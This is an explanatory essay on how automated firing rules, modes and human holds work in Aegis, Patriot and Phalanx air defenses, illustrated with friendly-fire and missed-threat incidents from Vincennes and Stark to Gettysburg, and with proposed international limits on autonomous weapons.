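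Before firing, the crew also asked nearby allies about the drone. This is a sensible check, but it works only if the people asked know about every friendly aircraft in the area. Several missions shared the Red Sea, including one led by the European Union and another by the United States. When nobody claims a drone, the crew must judge how likely it is that its owner would have answered if it were friendly.

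Operators sometimes have good reason to fly without using a transponder, since an enemy can use its replies to locate the aircraft. Mode 5 reduces this problem because it includes a last-chance query that a suitable transponder can answer even on standby, though not without power. If an aircraft must fly without replying, its operators have to give its route to every ship that could shoot at it, including ships that arrived the same week.

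### Tower 22 and the opposite error

A crew can also mistake an enemy for a friend. On January 28, 2024, a drone that nobody had tried to shoot down struck Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan, and killed three American soldiers. The next day, two anonymous officials said that the defenders might have confused it with an American drone returning to the base at the same time (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*).

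That account was preliminary and does not establish the cause. The same officials said that the drone had flown in low, so the base may instead have detected it too late or not at all. A radar that cannot detect low drones needs a better position or a second sensor, and changing the identification rules would not make up for it.

If the first account is correct, the defenders inferred that the incoming aircraft was friendly because a friendly drone was due and it looked like one. This is the reverse of the belief on Gettysburg that all friendly aircraft had landed. Expectation is useful evidence, but an enemy can benefit from it without forging any code, by arriving at the right moment. Expectation also accounts for only as many tracks as there are friendly aircraft due. The operators of a returning drone normally know its position from its control link. If they pass that position to the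 air defense crew, the crew can match it to one track on the display and see that a second track beside it is unexplained.

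## Aegis doctrine statements

The captain of an Aegis ship can approve rules in advance that govern how the computer labels tracks, queries them, hides them or fires on them, so the crew does not have to identify every track by hand. The Navy calls these rules doctrine statements. Each has the form "if a track meets these conditions, take this action", and the conditions can combine many of the limits described so far, such as bearing, speed, height and IFF replies.

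The rules run in a part of Aegis called Command and Decision (C&D). In the Navy's earlier shipboard system, the computer that held the picture of the airspace also ran some fairly simple what-if software. In Aegis, a separate C&D computer applies the rules to that picture, and the crew controls the rules on board, according to Defense Media Network's *Aegis Air Defense System at Thirty*. A Navy specification for technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, uses the term "doctrine management function" for the feature for entering such rules by hand.

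Calfee describes four kinds of doctrine. Weapons doctrine prepares missiles for launch or launches them. IFF doctrine automatically queries tracks at ranges and bearings the crew chooses. Identification doctrine labels a track by its height, speed, course and similar attributes, and crews use it mostly for airliners, which fly predictably. Drop-track doctrine removes clutter before it reaches the crew's displays. Only weapons doctrine launches missiles, but the other three kinds can change which tracks it applies to.

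Drop-track rules are hard to write because clutter can look like a missile. A former destroyer commander told Ziezulewicz (2025), in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*, that crews regularly see "leaders", long streaks that look like something heading for the ship at 780 knots and then vanish. He worried that crews drop clutter so routinely that they "could end up dropping a missile". At 780 knots, or about 400 m/s, a leader would pass any minimum speed meant for missiles. A filter that removes fast tracks that suddenly appear close to the ship could also remove a sea-skimming missile, because it appears in the same way. Without the filter, an automatic firing rule might launch at clutter such as blown sand. The crew could require a track to last five seconds longer before any rule applies to it, but a real missile at that speed would come 2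 km closer in that time.

### Semi-Auto, Auto SM and Auto-Special

Weapons doctrine comes in three types. Scharre, who had earlier led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, gives the fullest public account of them in *Army of None* (2018). With no weapons doctrine active, operators carry out each step of an engagement themselves. Under Semi-Auto, the computer does part of the firing solution, the calculations needed to send a missile to the target, and a person decides whether to fire. Under Auto SM, named after the Standard Missile that Aegis ships carry, the computer completes more of the steps, but a person must still act before the missile launches. Under Auto-Special, the computer fires on any track that meets the doctrine statement's conditions unless someone stops it.

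Calfee likewise distinguishes weapons doctrine that stops at the "Fire" button from doctrine that completes the engagement. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, then in charge of Aegis missile defense, made the distinction less clear in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*. He said that in "auto" the system could in some cases push the button itself, and that crews used "auto special" only in certain situations. This was a quick spoken summary, so Scharre's description is probably the better guide to Auto SM.

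The captain can have one statement that applies Auto SM to aircraft and another that applies Auto-Special to cruise missiles, both active at the same time. This suits the two threats because the crew gets less warning of a missile just above the waves than of a high-flying aircraft.

The arrangement works only if the conditions in the two statements distinguish aircraft from missiles. An active-duty officer told Ziezulewicz that a missile from Yemen was easy to recognize by its origin and speed, but that "all these drones just act like airplanes". A captain who wants automatic fire against slow drones has to write conditions that a light aircraft may also meet.

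### From draft to activation

The ship's doctrine review board starts drafting statements months before deployment. Its members are the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis. They consider the expected missions, intelligence assessments and information about the region, then recommend a set of statements for the captain to approve. A destroyer bound for the western Pacific might carry different statements from one bound for the Persian Gulf, because Chinese and Iranian missiles differ.

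When the ship arrives, the crew first tests the statements. Sailors set the Fire Inhibit Switch to red or remove its key, which cuts the voltage needed to launch a missile. They can then activate the statements amid real traffic and look for anything that would make the computer fire in peacetime. They would learn much less from testing in the ship's home port, where the air routes, radar clutter and military flights are different.

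The crew also groups statements into packages. Non-saturation packages are for times when operators can examine each threat, and saturation packages are for attacks that would overwhelm them. Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the Navy's Aegis training center when Scharre visited, said he would group his saturation doctrine so that one button activated all of it. Manual control works well against one or two missiles, he said, but the watch has only ten or twelve people. They may be directing fighters, fighting small boats and launching a helicopter when cruise missiles arrive from several directions.

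Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine. The captain can delegate that authority to the tactical action officer, who runs the combat information center during a watch, but only in writing as part of official orders. Druggan said that "we can't blame the algorithm for a mishap" and that the captain remains accountable for every weapon that leaves the ship.

Galluch told Scharre that he would not sail with weapons doctrine active unless he expected a fight, and that he was comfortable spending months in the Gulf with none active. A crew can activate a tested statement in seconds, so waiting adds little risk if there is some warning of an attack. The risk is greater if the first sign is a missile at the horizon. The hypothetical ship at the start had about 26 seconds for everything from classification to the decision to fire, and activating a statement would use some of that time.

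### Two sensible rules that overlap

Real doctrine statements are secret, so this example uses an invented set to show how they can interact. It uses the five labels from Calfee's simulation: friend, neutral, unknown, suspect and hostile. Every track begins as unknown and keeps its label until a person or another rule changes it.

| Rule | If the track is... | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Query (IFF) | within 100 km, with no query in the past 20 seconds | query it in Modes 3 and 5 |
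| Airway (identification) | inside a published airway, above 6,000 m and answering in Mode 3 | label it neutral |
| Low Approach (identification) | coming from the hostile coast, below 1,000 m, faster than 60 m/s and not answering in Mode 5 | label it suspect |
| Close Defense (Auto-Special) | labeled suspect or hostile, within 20 km and predicted to pass within 1 km of the ship | fire |

Low Approach is reasonable because it only changes a symbol on a display. Its speed limit is low enough to include drones, and if it labels a harmless aircraft as suspect, an operator can look at the track and correct the label. Close Defense also seems reasonable if its author assumes that an operator has already judged every suspect track, because the rule then does not need limits on speed or height.

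Suppose a small civil aircraft takes off from the coast to pick up a patient from an oil platform beyond the ship. It flies at 600 m and 100 m/s, on a course that passes almost over the ship. It answers in Mode 3, but it has no Mode 5 equipment and is too low for the Airway rule. At 60 km, Low Approach changes its label to suspect. After another 400 seconds it reaches 20 km, where it meets every condition of Close Defense and the computer fires. Someone would probably have corrected the label in that time on a quiet night, but perhaps nobody would have looked at it during an attack.

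Let K be the set of tracks that meet the range and path conditions of Close Defense, H the tracks that operators have labeled suspect or hostile, and I the tracks that Low Approach has labeled suspect. Adding Low Approach changes the set of tracks the computer may fire on from K ∩ H to K ∩ (H ∪ I), even though nobody has edited the firing rule.

The set I is also larger than it looks, because an aircraft keeps its label after it climbs. An aircraft that dips below 1,000 m for a minute and then climbs to 3,000 m can still meet the conditions of Close Defense at a height that Low Approach would have excluded.

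Labels can also come from outside the ship. The former destroyer commander told Ziezulewicz that someone can force an identity onto a track over Link 16 even if another crew disagrees. He also described "swapped" tracks, in which operators or the radar confuse a jet with a drone at the same bearing and range but a lower altitude. If the swap exchanges their labels, a firing rule that relies on labels would apply to the friendly jet and exempt the hostile drone.

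The fault appears only when both rules are active and nobody intervenes. The computer then orders a launch at 20 km, the red switch blocks it, and the crew sees which track would have been hit. Testing the rules one at a time would not expose the fault. With only Low Approach active, the civil aircraft becomes suspect, an operator notices its Mode 3 code and relabels it neutral, and the crew concludes that the rule works. With only Close Defense active, the aircraft stays unknown and the computer does not engage it.

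Galluch said that his crews looked at how grouped statements overlap and what the effects would be. Packages make this checking practical. Twelve statements form 66 pairs, and switching each one on or off separately allows 4,096 combinations, far more than a crew can test thoroughly. It can thoroughly test three or four packages. If someone under pressure activates one more statement on top of a tested package, the risk of an untested overlap returns.

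A test on live traffic may also miss the awkward case. If the civil aircraft flies past at random times, on average twice a week, a 24-hour test has about a 75 percent chance of missing it, and a week-long test has about a 14 percent chance. Simulated tracks avoid the wait, provided someone thinks to include a low civil flight. Aegis has long been able to produce them, because a third computer can feed invented pictures to the other two for training.

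Calfee intended his simulation partly to help crews develop doctrine, but it would not have caught this fault. He programmed only one type of Aegis doctrine, Auto-Special, so no identification rule in the simulation could relabel a track. The review board can check for the fault more simply, without a simulation, by listing the labels that each firing rule accepts and then tracing every person, rule and data link that can assign them.

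The crew could correct Close Defense by adding a minimum speed of 200 m/s, but the rule would then not cover slow drones. Accepting only labels that operators have assigned would also protect the aircraft, but operators would have to label every missile in a saturation attack. It is probably better to split the rule, with Auto-Special for tracks above 200 m/s and Auto SM for slower ones. At 20 km, a track flying at 100 m/s is still 200 seconds away, which is enough time for someone to check it before pressing the button.

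### The demonstration at Dahlgren

Scharre watched Galluch's sailors run engagements in a simulator at the training center in Dahlgren, Virginia. They used the same kinds of terminals as on a ship, and Galluch played the captain. The Navy did not let Scharre record their exact commands but allowed him to describe what he saw.

The sailors began with a manual shot at one simulated track, reporting each step as they built the firing solution. Galluch ordered the tactical action officer to turn the switch to green, and after another order, a sailor pressed the fire button. The process took well under a minute. With Semi-Auto active, the time to fire fell by more than half. The sailors then repeated the engagement with Auto SM.

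For Auto-Special, the crew activated the doctrine while the switch was still red, so the computer could not launch. When a simulated threat appeared, Galluch ordered the switch to green, and a sailor reported that the missiles had launched after what Scharre described as "only a handful of heartbeats". The officer immediately turned the switch back to red. In a final run, the crew let the computer fire, then pressed a button that destroyed the missile in flight a few seconds later.

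Scharre concluded that the crew respected the automation but did not trust it. He also saw that, despite the mode's name, a person was still in the loop, because with a single track on the screen, an officer who turns the switch to green is in effect approving that shot. In a saturation attack, turning the switch back and forth for every missile would sacrifice much of the speed that justified Auto-Special. The officer would presumably leave the switch green, and one turn would cover every track that met an active statement.

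The abort button also gives less protection than the simulation might suggest. The interceptor in the opening example took 14 seconds to fly 10 km. If destroying it takes three seconds, the crew has at most 11 seconds to realize that the target is friendly. In the simulator, the sailors only had to carry out Galluch's order to abort and did not have to discover a mistake first.

If the manual shot took 50 seconds, it would take almost twice the 26 seconds available to the hypothetical ship. A Semi-Auto shot would take less than half as long and would just fit, so a captain facing one missile may not need Auto-Special. Human hesitation can still use up the time saved. After interviewing air defense experts, Calfee allowed his simulated officers up to 15 seconds to classify an aircraft if they were aggressive decision-makers and up to 30 if they were cautious.

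### Rules by captains and rules by designers

Scharre contrasts Aegis with the Patriot of 2003. Patriot crews could choose among a handful of operating modes, but designers had written the rules for those modes years earlier, and the operators might not fully understand the intent behind them. On an Aegis ship, the people who write and approve the rules are aboard. Rank and experience also differed. Galluch had 18 years of experience and had served on three Aegis ships before he took command of the destroyer USS Ramage. The officer who made the decision in the first Patriot shootdown was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training.

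The contrast is useful but slightly overstated, because Patriot crews could also enter narrower classification criteria by hand, and Aegis captains depend on a great deal that they did not write. A captain can write a statement that applies only to tracks with no Mode 5 reply, but engineers wrote the software that attaches each reply to a track. If that software loses a friendly aircraft's reply, even a carefully written statement will treat the aircraft as if it had not replied.

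Druggan said his program already used AI to derive some specifications for the algorithms that pick out the real target in a ballistic missile attack, but the ship's doctrine remained a set of written rules. A captain can read those rules and consider how each one would apply to an airliner, which is much harder with criteria derived from terabytes of test data.

Local rules are harder to test. Designers can try one set of Patriot rules in formal trials and then send it to every battery. If each Aegis ship has its own statements, its crew has to find the mistakes in them, and a lesson from one ship may not apply to the next. The method therefore depends heavily on the crew's skill and practice. Hawley, the psychologist who studied the Patriot losses, told Scharre that the Navy had spent a lot of money learning how to use Aegis without repeating the Vincennes disaster. He said daily use at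 sea gives crews steady feedback, whereas Patriot crews trained in what he called a "sham environment". He doubted that the Army would insist on comparable rigor.

### The record since Vincennes

In 2018 Scharre wrote that there had been no similar incident in the nearly thirty years since Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner. He took this as evidence that people can operate a complex and dangerous system very reliably. That record ended in December 2024, when Gettysburg shot down one US Navy jet and narrowly missed another. Nobody died, and the aircraft were military, but again an Aegis cruiser's crew misidentified an aircraft and its captain decided to fire.

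The clean record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Months at sea with no weapons doctrine active show that captains are cautious, but they do not test how Auto-Special behaves. Aegis crews had also fired at few real targets before the Red Sea fighting. Bradley Martin, a retired surface warfare officer, told Ziezulewicz that ships there had fought far more engagements in a year than the Navy had in the previous 50 years. Suppose Aegis crews had engaged 20 real targets between 1988 and 2018 without a mistake. By the 3/n rule of thumb, the true error rate could still have been as high as about 15 percent.

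Public accounts of Gettysburg suggest that a person decided to fire, because investigators faulted the captain's decision to shoot. The Aviationist, The War Zone and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) do not report that Auto-Special was active. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it, which is consistent with a system that required human approval, although a person can also stop an Auto-Special engagement. Air Force Times notes that the Navy redacted many of the investigation's conclusions. The crew may have used Semi-Auto or Auto SM to prepare the shots, and the jets' "unknown" labels may have come from an identification rule.

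The loss is therefore little evidence of how safe Auto-Special is, but it shows that the human step in the other modes is a weak safeguard when the person relies on the same faulty IFF data that a rule would use.

Whether a rule would have done better depends on its criteria. Scharre argues that more automation might have helped on Vincennes, because "well-crafted" doctrine should not have caused the system to fire on an airliner that was sending a civil code on a commercial route. But the invented Low Approach rule would probably have labeled the airliner suspect soon after takeoff, and the label would have stayed as it climbed. On Gettysburg, a cruise missile rule with a minimum speed of 200 m/s would have excluded a jet that had slowed to 140 knots (about 72 m/s) for landing, whatever the IFF display showed, but a rule for slow drones might have included it.

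### Changes during the Red Sea fighting

After the destroyer USS Carney shot down three cruise missiles from Yemen on October 19, 2023, the Navy's surface warfare tactics center set up a round-the-clock watch to advise ships. The center later moved to weekly meetings with crews and commanders. Each crew sent a "storyboard" of its engagements along with radar and combat system data, according to Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024). Specialists ashore then recommended changes to tactics and to how the ships' systems were configured.

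Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, the Navy's director of surface warfare, described the same process in CSIS's *Operations in the Red Sea* (2024). Tactics instructors in the United States quickly reviewed each engagement and told the crew whether to adjust the next one. The Navy also passed the lessons to the groups due to deploy next. Janes reported that Carney's captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, credited this remote support with helping his crew adapt its use of Aegis.

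None of these officers described a change to a particular doctrine statement. The closest public hint came from Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, who commanded the tactics center. He told Defense News, in an article carried by Navy Times, that crews had to tailor their systems to the local enemy, for instance by focusing on "certain speed characteristics" seen in the Red Sea instead of those of Chinese or Russian missiles. He could have meant doctrine, radar settings or both. This tailoring resembles the narrowing that the British inquiry found Patriot lacked in 2003, and it carries the same risk of missing a weapon that nobody expected. Fabey's *Radar and tactics modifications help USN forces counter Houthi unmanned threats* also reports changes to ship and aircraft radars and to tactics, but describes no firing rules.

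The Navy also changed the software that runs the statements. By March 2024 some ships in the region had updates to help them counter drones, and the Abraham Lincoln carrier group had tested adjustments before the Navy sent them to ships in the Middle East. Marks reported a "significant increase in capability" but would not say what had changed. In about 2021, Druggan had said that ships running Baseline 9, then the newest version of Aegis in service, usually got two significant upgrades a year. A sponsored article for Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis, later described crews installing small updates "over the air" in the Red Sea and said that going from a need to a certified update took "a matter of days" (Breaking Defense, 2025).

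In December 2025, officers briefing reporters on the Gettysburg loss spoke of software repairs and training, but The War Zone's account of the briefing mentions no change in how captains write or activate doctrine. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending it to dozens of Navy units so they could revise their policies and practices. Any resulting changes to doctrine would probably stay secret.

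Fast software updates create extra work for the people who test doctrine statements. If new software measures speed differently or matches more IFF replies to tracks, an unchanged statement may apply to different aircraft. The crew would then need to repeat its tests with the Fire Inhibit Switch on red, during which the ship could not launch a missile. This is a minor inconvenience in quiet waters, but in the Red Sea another ship would have to cover the one being tested, or the crew would have to rely on tests done ashore, without the local traffic and clutter.

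## Firing modes, keys and time limits

An Aegis crew can keep its firing rules active and still block every launch with one key. Phalanx, Patriot and the guns that defend bases have simpler controls, usually two or three firing modes and a way to hold fire. The mode determines whether a person has to act before the weapon fires on a track that meets the conditions on place, speed and identity, but not which tracks meet them. A mistake in any other limit is therefore most dangerous in automatic mode, when no one has to act first.

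### Moving between modes

Phalanx has two main firing modes. In automatic, the computer picks the target, fires, and checks whether the target is destroyed. In manual, the computer picks the target and recommends firing, and an operator fires the gun. In standby, the gun has power but does not engage anything. A technician selects the mode at a panel in the combat information center or at a second panel near the gun. Public descriptions give less detail about who orders the mode, but it is presumably the captain or the tactical action officer.

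Manual mode adds the operator's reaction time to an engagement that lasts only seconds. A missile at 280 m/s covers the last 2 km in about seven seconds. If the operator takes three seconds to react, the missile travels 840 m in that time. The Navy's ship-systems command, NAVSEA, describes close-in weapons as made for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times".

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must authorize each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it. The crew separately sets identification to automatic or manual. In Hawley's account, semi-automatic Patriot was only slightly more automated than the missile system before it, but the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a defense against nuclear missiles that the Army ran briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard's computer controlled the battle by itself once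 someone had authorized it to start. That much automation was reasonable at the edge of space during a nuclear war, but much less so in airspace full of friendly jets.

When the Army first fielded Patriot, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because people could not carry out all the steps of a ballistic missile engagement quickly enough. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing and gives operators few chances to influence an engagement once it has begun.

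A crew can restrict automatic firing to ballistic missiles. A Pentagon official told the news agency UPI (2003) that crews could "create a fence so no aircraft can be a target". The batteries involved in the loss of the F/A-18 on April 2, 2003, were in an automatic mode for ballistic missiles, but this restriction did not exclude the track because the computer had labeled it a ballistic missile.

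Land-based rocket defenses leave even less time for approval. When the Army's C-RAM detects an incoming round, it switches on strobe lights to warn people nearby and authorizes the gun to fire, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*. Suppose a mortar bomb is in the air for 25 seconds, the radar needs 6 seconds to confirm its path, and the gun can reach it only in the last 8. That leaves 11 seconds to warn the base, point the gun and make sure no helicopter is in the way. An operator can do more good by clearing the airspace before the attack than by examining the bomb's track during it. Public descriptions do not make clear who may put these guns into automatic mode or whether every base used the same rule.

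### What a hold stops

UPI lists three Patriot overrides: engage hold, cease fire and hold fire. Engage hold prevents automatic launches at one track. In ordinary US air defense usage, cease fire stops new launches but lets missiles already in flight continue, while hold fire also requires the crew to destroy those missiles if possible. If the crew gives the wrong order, a missile already in flight may still hit an aircraft the crew meant to spare.

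| Control | Effect on the next shot | Effect on a shot already fired |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot engage hold | No automatic launch at that track | None |
| Patriot cease fire | No new launch at the target | None |
| Patriot hold fire | No new launch at the target | Destroys the missile, if there is time |
| Patriot launchers on standby | No launch from those launchers | None |
| Phalanx hold fire | Gun does not fire | None |
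| Aegis Fire Inhibit Switch | No voltage to launch a missile | None |

Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of the F/A-18, was killed six seconds after he radioed that he had seen two missiles launched, UPI reported. The battalion's tactical director would have had perhaps a few seconds longer to realize that the order to ready the launchers had caused a launch, doubt the missile symbol and order the missiles destroyed. An Army board recommended a reprimand. Hawley called this hindsight bias, and the short time available supports his view.

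Rounds fired from a gun cannot be recalled. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* gives Phalanx's firing rate as 3,000 rounds a minute, so the gun fires 50 rounds during each second that an operator hesitates. A hold-fire control is therefore most useful before the gun starts. On Vincennes in 1988, the working Phalanx was in automatic with "hold fire" on, which shows that the two controls are separate. This setting lets the crew keep the gun searching and release the hold when they want it to fire.

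These controls also differ in whether they depend on software. The Aegis switch is a hardware cutout that removes a voltage needed for launch. Patriot's overrides go through the control computer. Its launchers receive their commands from the control station by fiber-optic cable or radio, according to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of an Army field manual. Public sources do not establish whether standby physically breaks a firing circuit or only makes the launcher reject commands, and they are no clearer about the hold on Phalanx. If either is only a software state, the same fault that creates a false target could in principle also disable it.

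The 2003 order to keep Patriot launchers on standby showed another danger of a cutout. When the computers were in automatic mode and a matching track was on the screen, readying a launcher amounted to firing it. The Aegis sailors at Dahlgren used their key in the same way, but they knew that turning it to green would release a missile.

### When automatic operation ends

In the public record, people end automatic operation by procedure. No public description of Phalanx, Patriot or Aegis includes a timer that switches automatic mode off after a set time. A captain can order it off when a raid ends, when the ship enters a lower readiness condition (a standing level of crew alertness), or when a friendly aircraft is due. If nobody gives the order, the mode stays on. Directive 3000.09 requires engagements to fit the time frame that commanders intend, but a commander's order can meet that requirement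 without a timer.

The length of time matters because every hour in automatic mode adds to the chance that a harmless aircraft will meet all the conditions. If such aircraft arrive at random, on average λ per day, the chance of at least one during T days is

1 − e^(−λT)

Suppose an aircraft that the envelope would wrongly include passes once every 10 days on average, so λ is 0.1 per day. Leaving automatic mode on for a month makes at least one encounter 95 percent likely. Switching it on only for a single two-hour alert reduces the chance to under 1 percent, but sixty such alerts add up to five days, which raises the chance to 39 percent.

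A timer would protect a crew against forgetting, but it could also expire during an attack. If a captain set it for 30 minutes, someone would have to renew it before it ran out, possibly when the watch was busiest. A reminder that sounded every 30 minutes until someone confirmed the mode would avoid that problem, although a tired operator may learn to confirm it without thinking.

Procedure also fails when nobody is at the controls. According to UPI, the Washington Post reported that a Patriot crew left their battery in automatic mode when they took cover from artillery, just before its radar locked on to a US F-16 in March 2003. If the report is right, nobody was supervising the battery when it locked on, although it was nominally under human supervision. The encounter ended when the pilot fired a missile that disabled the radar. Even a crew at its consoles may not be watching closely. Major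 General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center after the war, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

A different kind of time limit would make the crew wait before firing. UPI describes a simulated test, presented at a workshop in 1995, that measured how long aircraft strayed from the expected friendly flight path within a Patriot's range. Friendly aircraft strayed for 30 to 79 seconds, and every hostile aircraft for at least 90. Waiting 60 seconds after acquiring the target would have cut the likelihood of friendly fire by 86 percent without letting any more hostile aircraft through.

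This is a very good result for one rule, but it depends on the target being an aircraft. In 60 seconds, a jet at 250 m/s flies 15 km, and a long-range battery can often wait that long. A Scud at 1,676 m/s flies about 100 km in the same time. The rule might not have saved the Tornado either, because the battery crew believed they were facing an anti-radiation missile. At 600 m/s, such a missile would cover the 25 km to the battery in 42 seconds, so a crew that believed this could not have waited a minute. Hawley's 2007 report says the crew had less than 10 seconds to decide, while the British inquiry says about a minute. The shorter figure may cover only the final choice to fire.

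### The Patriot restriction after April 2003

After the F/A-18's loss, US commanders barred Patriot crews from setting their launchers to "fully automatic modes", according to an article on the website Trench Art about clashes between Patriot crews and friendly pilots. The article does not cite an order, describe exceptions or give an end date for the ban.

No public official account confirms a ban in those terms. Neither the Defense Science Board's summary nor the U.S. Army's December 2004 statement on changes to Patriot mentions one. The Board's full report and the boards of inquiry are classified, so an order may well exist, but its scope and duration have not been established.

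The wording of the reported ban is also ambiguous. Automatic mode is a setting on Patriot's control computer, while ready and standby are states of the launchers. Commanders might have forbidden automatic mode for all targets, forbidden it only for aircraft, or repeated the earlier order to keep launchers on standby. A complete ban on automatic mode would have badly weakened the defense against ballistic missiles, which was the batteries' main job. Keeping launchers on standby would have preserved the computer's help but left in place the hazard that had just killed White.

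The better-documented restriction was on who could authorize an engagement. Hawley, who worked for the Army but was giving his own views, writes that the Air Force let Patriot crews engage only with its specific permission. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so in his view the rule took Patriot "out of the fight". The batteries fired no more missiles in that campaign and, by luck, had no more ballistic missiles to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in January 2017.

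That rule could have amounted to a ban in practice, since a battery that needs permission for each shot cannot leave ready launchers under automatic control. Crews may still have used the setting, however. Hawley's 2007 report quotes the Defense Science Board as advising that Patriot "should migrate" toward keeping a person in the loop, which suggests that the change had not yet been made in 2004. Developers also tested a larger battalion command post, modeled partly on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser, that would take over firing decisions from the two people in a battery's van.

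### USS Stark and USS Gravely

The attack on the frigate USS Stark shows the danger of leaving available automation unused. On the evening of May 17, 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the ship in the central Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. Stark did not fire a weapon or launch a decoy.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) later released with many passages removed. He found that the crew had tracked the fighter continuously after gaining radar contact. The fighter turned toward the ship from 30 miles away, and the first missile hit less than five minutes later. The tactical action officer had assumed that the fighter would pass no closer than 11 nautical miles, although its missiles had a range of about 38. The watch was preparing to collect data for a routine report on the encounter.

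Phalanx was still in standby. The technician assigned to operate it had left the combat information center on personal business, and the weapons control officer's position was also empty when the attack began. The captain, Glenn Brindel, had gone to his cabin. According to a U.S. Naval Institute timeline, the crew put the gun in standby at about 9:08 p.m., as the Iraqi pilot was firing his second missile. Brindel said he had the gun in a manual mode, according to the Los Angeles Times. The accounts conflict, but the gun needed a person to operate it in either state.

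Automatic mode would have improved Stark's chances, but they might still have been poor. On ships of this class, Phalanx sits above the hangar at the stern, and both missiles hit the port side well forward. The superstructure may have blocked the gun's view until the ship turned, and someone would still have had to recognize the attack before turning the ship. The risk from switching the gun on seems small by comparison. The Mirage never needed to come within Phalanx's range, so the gun would have had little opportunity to shoot down an innocent aircraft on the same path.

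Nearly 37 years later, on January 30, 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely did shoot down a Houthi cruise missile in the Red Sea. US officials told CNN that the ship used its Phalanx and that the missile had come within about a mile, whereas destroyers had usually hit earlier missiles at eight miles or more. At 280 m/s, a missile a mile away is less than six seconds from impact. Central Command's short statement did not include the gun's mode or the reason the missile got so close.

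Gravely is good evidence for having the gun ready but weaker evidence for automatic mode, because an operator who was already watching the display could have pressed the button in time. On Stark, someone would first have had to return to the console. Automatic mode has also led to friendly fire, in 1991, when a gun in that mode fired the burst that hit USS Missouri.

### Comparing the losses

The loss comparison used earlier for a silent track also applies to the choice of mode. Let p be the probability that the track is hostile, F the loss from hitting a friend, and M the loss from letting an enemy through. The expected loss is (1 − p) × F from firing and p × M from holding fire, so firing is better when p exceeds F / (F + M).

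Suppose 300 people are aboard the ship and a missile that gets through kills all of them. If a mistaken shot would kill a jet's crew of two, the threshold is 2/302, or about 0.7 percent. If it would kill 290 people on an airliner, the threshold is 290/590, or about 49 percent. A captain far from any airway could therefore justify automatic fire on very weak evidence, while a captain under one would need a track to be about as likely hostile as not.

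The value of M makes a great difference. Stark took two hits and lost 37 people, not its whole crew, which is why the earlier example gave higher thresholds of 5 and 89 percent. A fuller version would include the chance a that the shot destroys a friend, the chance b that an enemy left alone hits the ship, and the chance s that firing prevents that hit:

p > aF / (aF + sbM)

If M is again 300, and we use invented values of 0.9 for a and 0.5 for both b and s, the thresholds are about 2 percent for the jet and 78 percent for the airliner. The case for firing on doubtful tracks is weaker when the gun often misses or the ship has other defenses.

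The 0.7 percent threshold, taken literally, would allow a crew to shoot down 150 friendly jets for each missile it stopped. No navy could operate that way, because its pilots would refuse to fly nearby or would defend themselves. Allied pilots reacted in a similar way in Iraq, although Patriots shot down only two friendly aircraft in the whole campaign. Trench Art quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth on pilots who dropped chaff, maneuvered hard and made frantic radio calls when Patriot radars locked on to them. After the F-16 disabled a Patriot radar, another pilot remarked that it could no longer be used to target them.

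The formula also leaves out the option of waiting, although the 1995 test suggests that a minute's delay can help more than any adjustment to the threshold. It gives the lives of sailors and airline passengers equal weight, whereas the law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, however many sailors are aboard the ship.

The hardest quantity to know is p. A captain who orders automatic mode must estimate it for tracks that have not yet appeared, and even an operator approving a single shot can get it badly wrong, as the crews of Vincennes and Gettysburg did. The comparison is therefore more useful for identifying where automatic fire is clearly a bad idea than for choosing a number to set on a console.

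### Proposed international limits

Diplomats have debated whether some of these choices should be legal obligations. In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, proposed new rules on autonomous weapons. It proposed banning those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use, for instance by excluding places where civilians are present. It also called for human supervision with time to intervene and switch the weapon off.

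The ICRC counts a weapon as autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without human intervention, so its definition covers air defenses in automatic mode. It listed such defenses among its examples of autonomous weapons already used under fairly tight constraints. Phalanx meets most of the proposed limits when a ship is alone at sea, because it fires at objects moving like missiles, within about 2 km, with a crew aboard. Patriot fits the limits less easily because its range is far longer and can cover civilian air routes. Any automatic mode that accepts aircraft as targets would conflict with the proposal on civilians if used under a busy airway, however skilled the crew.

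States have discussed similar limits in Geneva under the UN's 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 their group of experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation, but each state judges when that is necessary. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block stronger wording. In October 2023, the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty by 2026. The General Assembly has supported the talks by large majorities, but the United States and Russia were among the few countries to vote against its 2025 resolution.

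No treaty containing these limits is in force at the end of 2026. The experts' mandate ran until the Convention's review conference in November. A new protocol adopted there would not yet bind any state, because a protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it, and only for the states that have joined.

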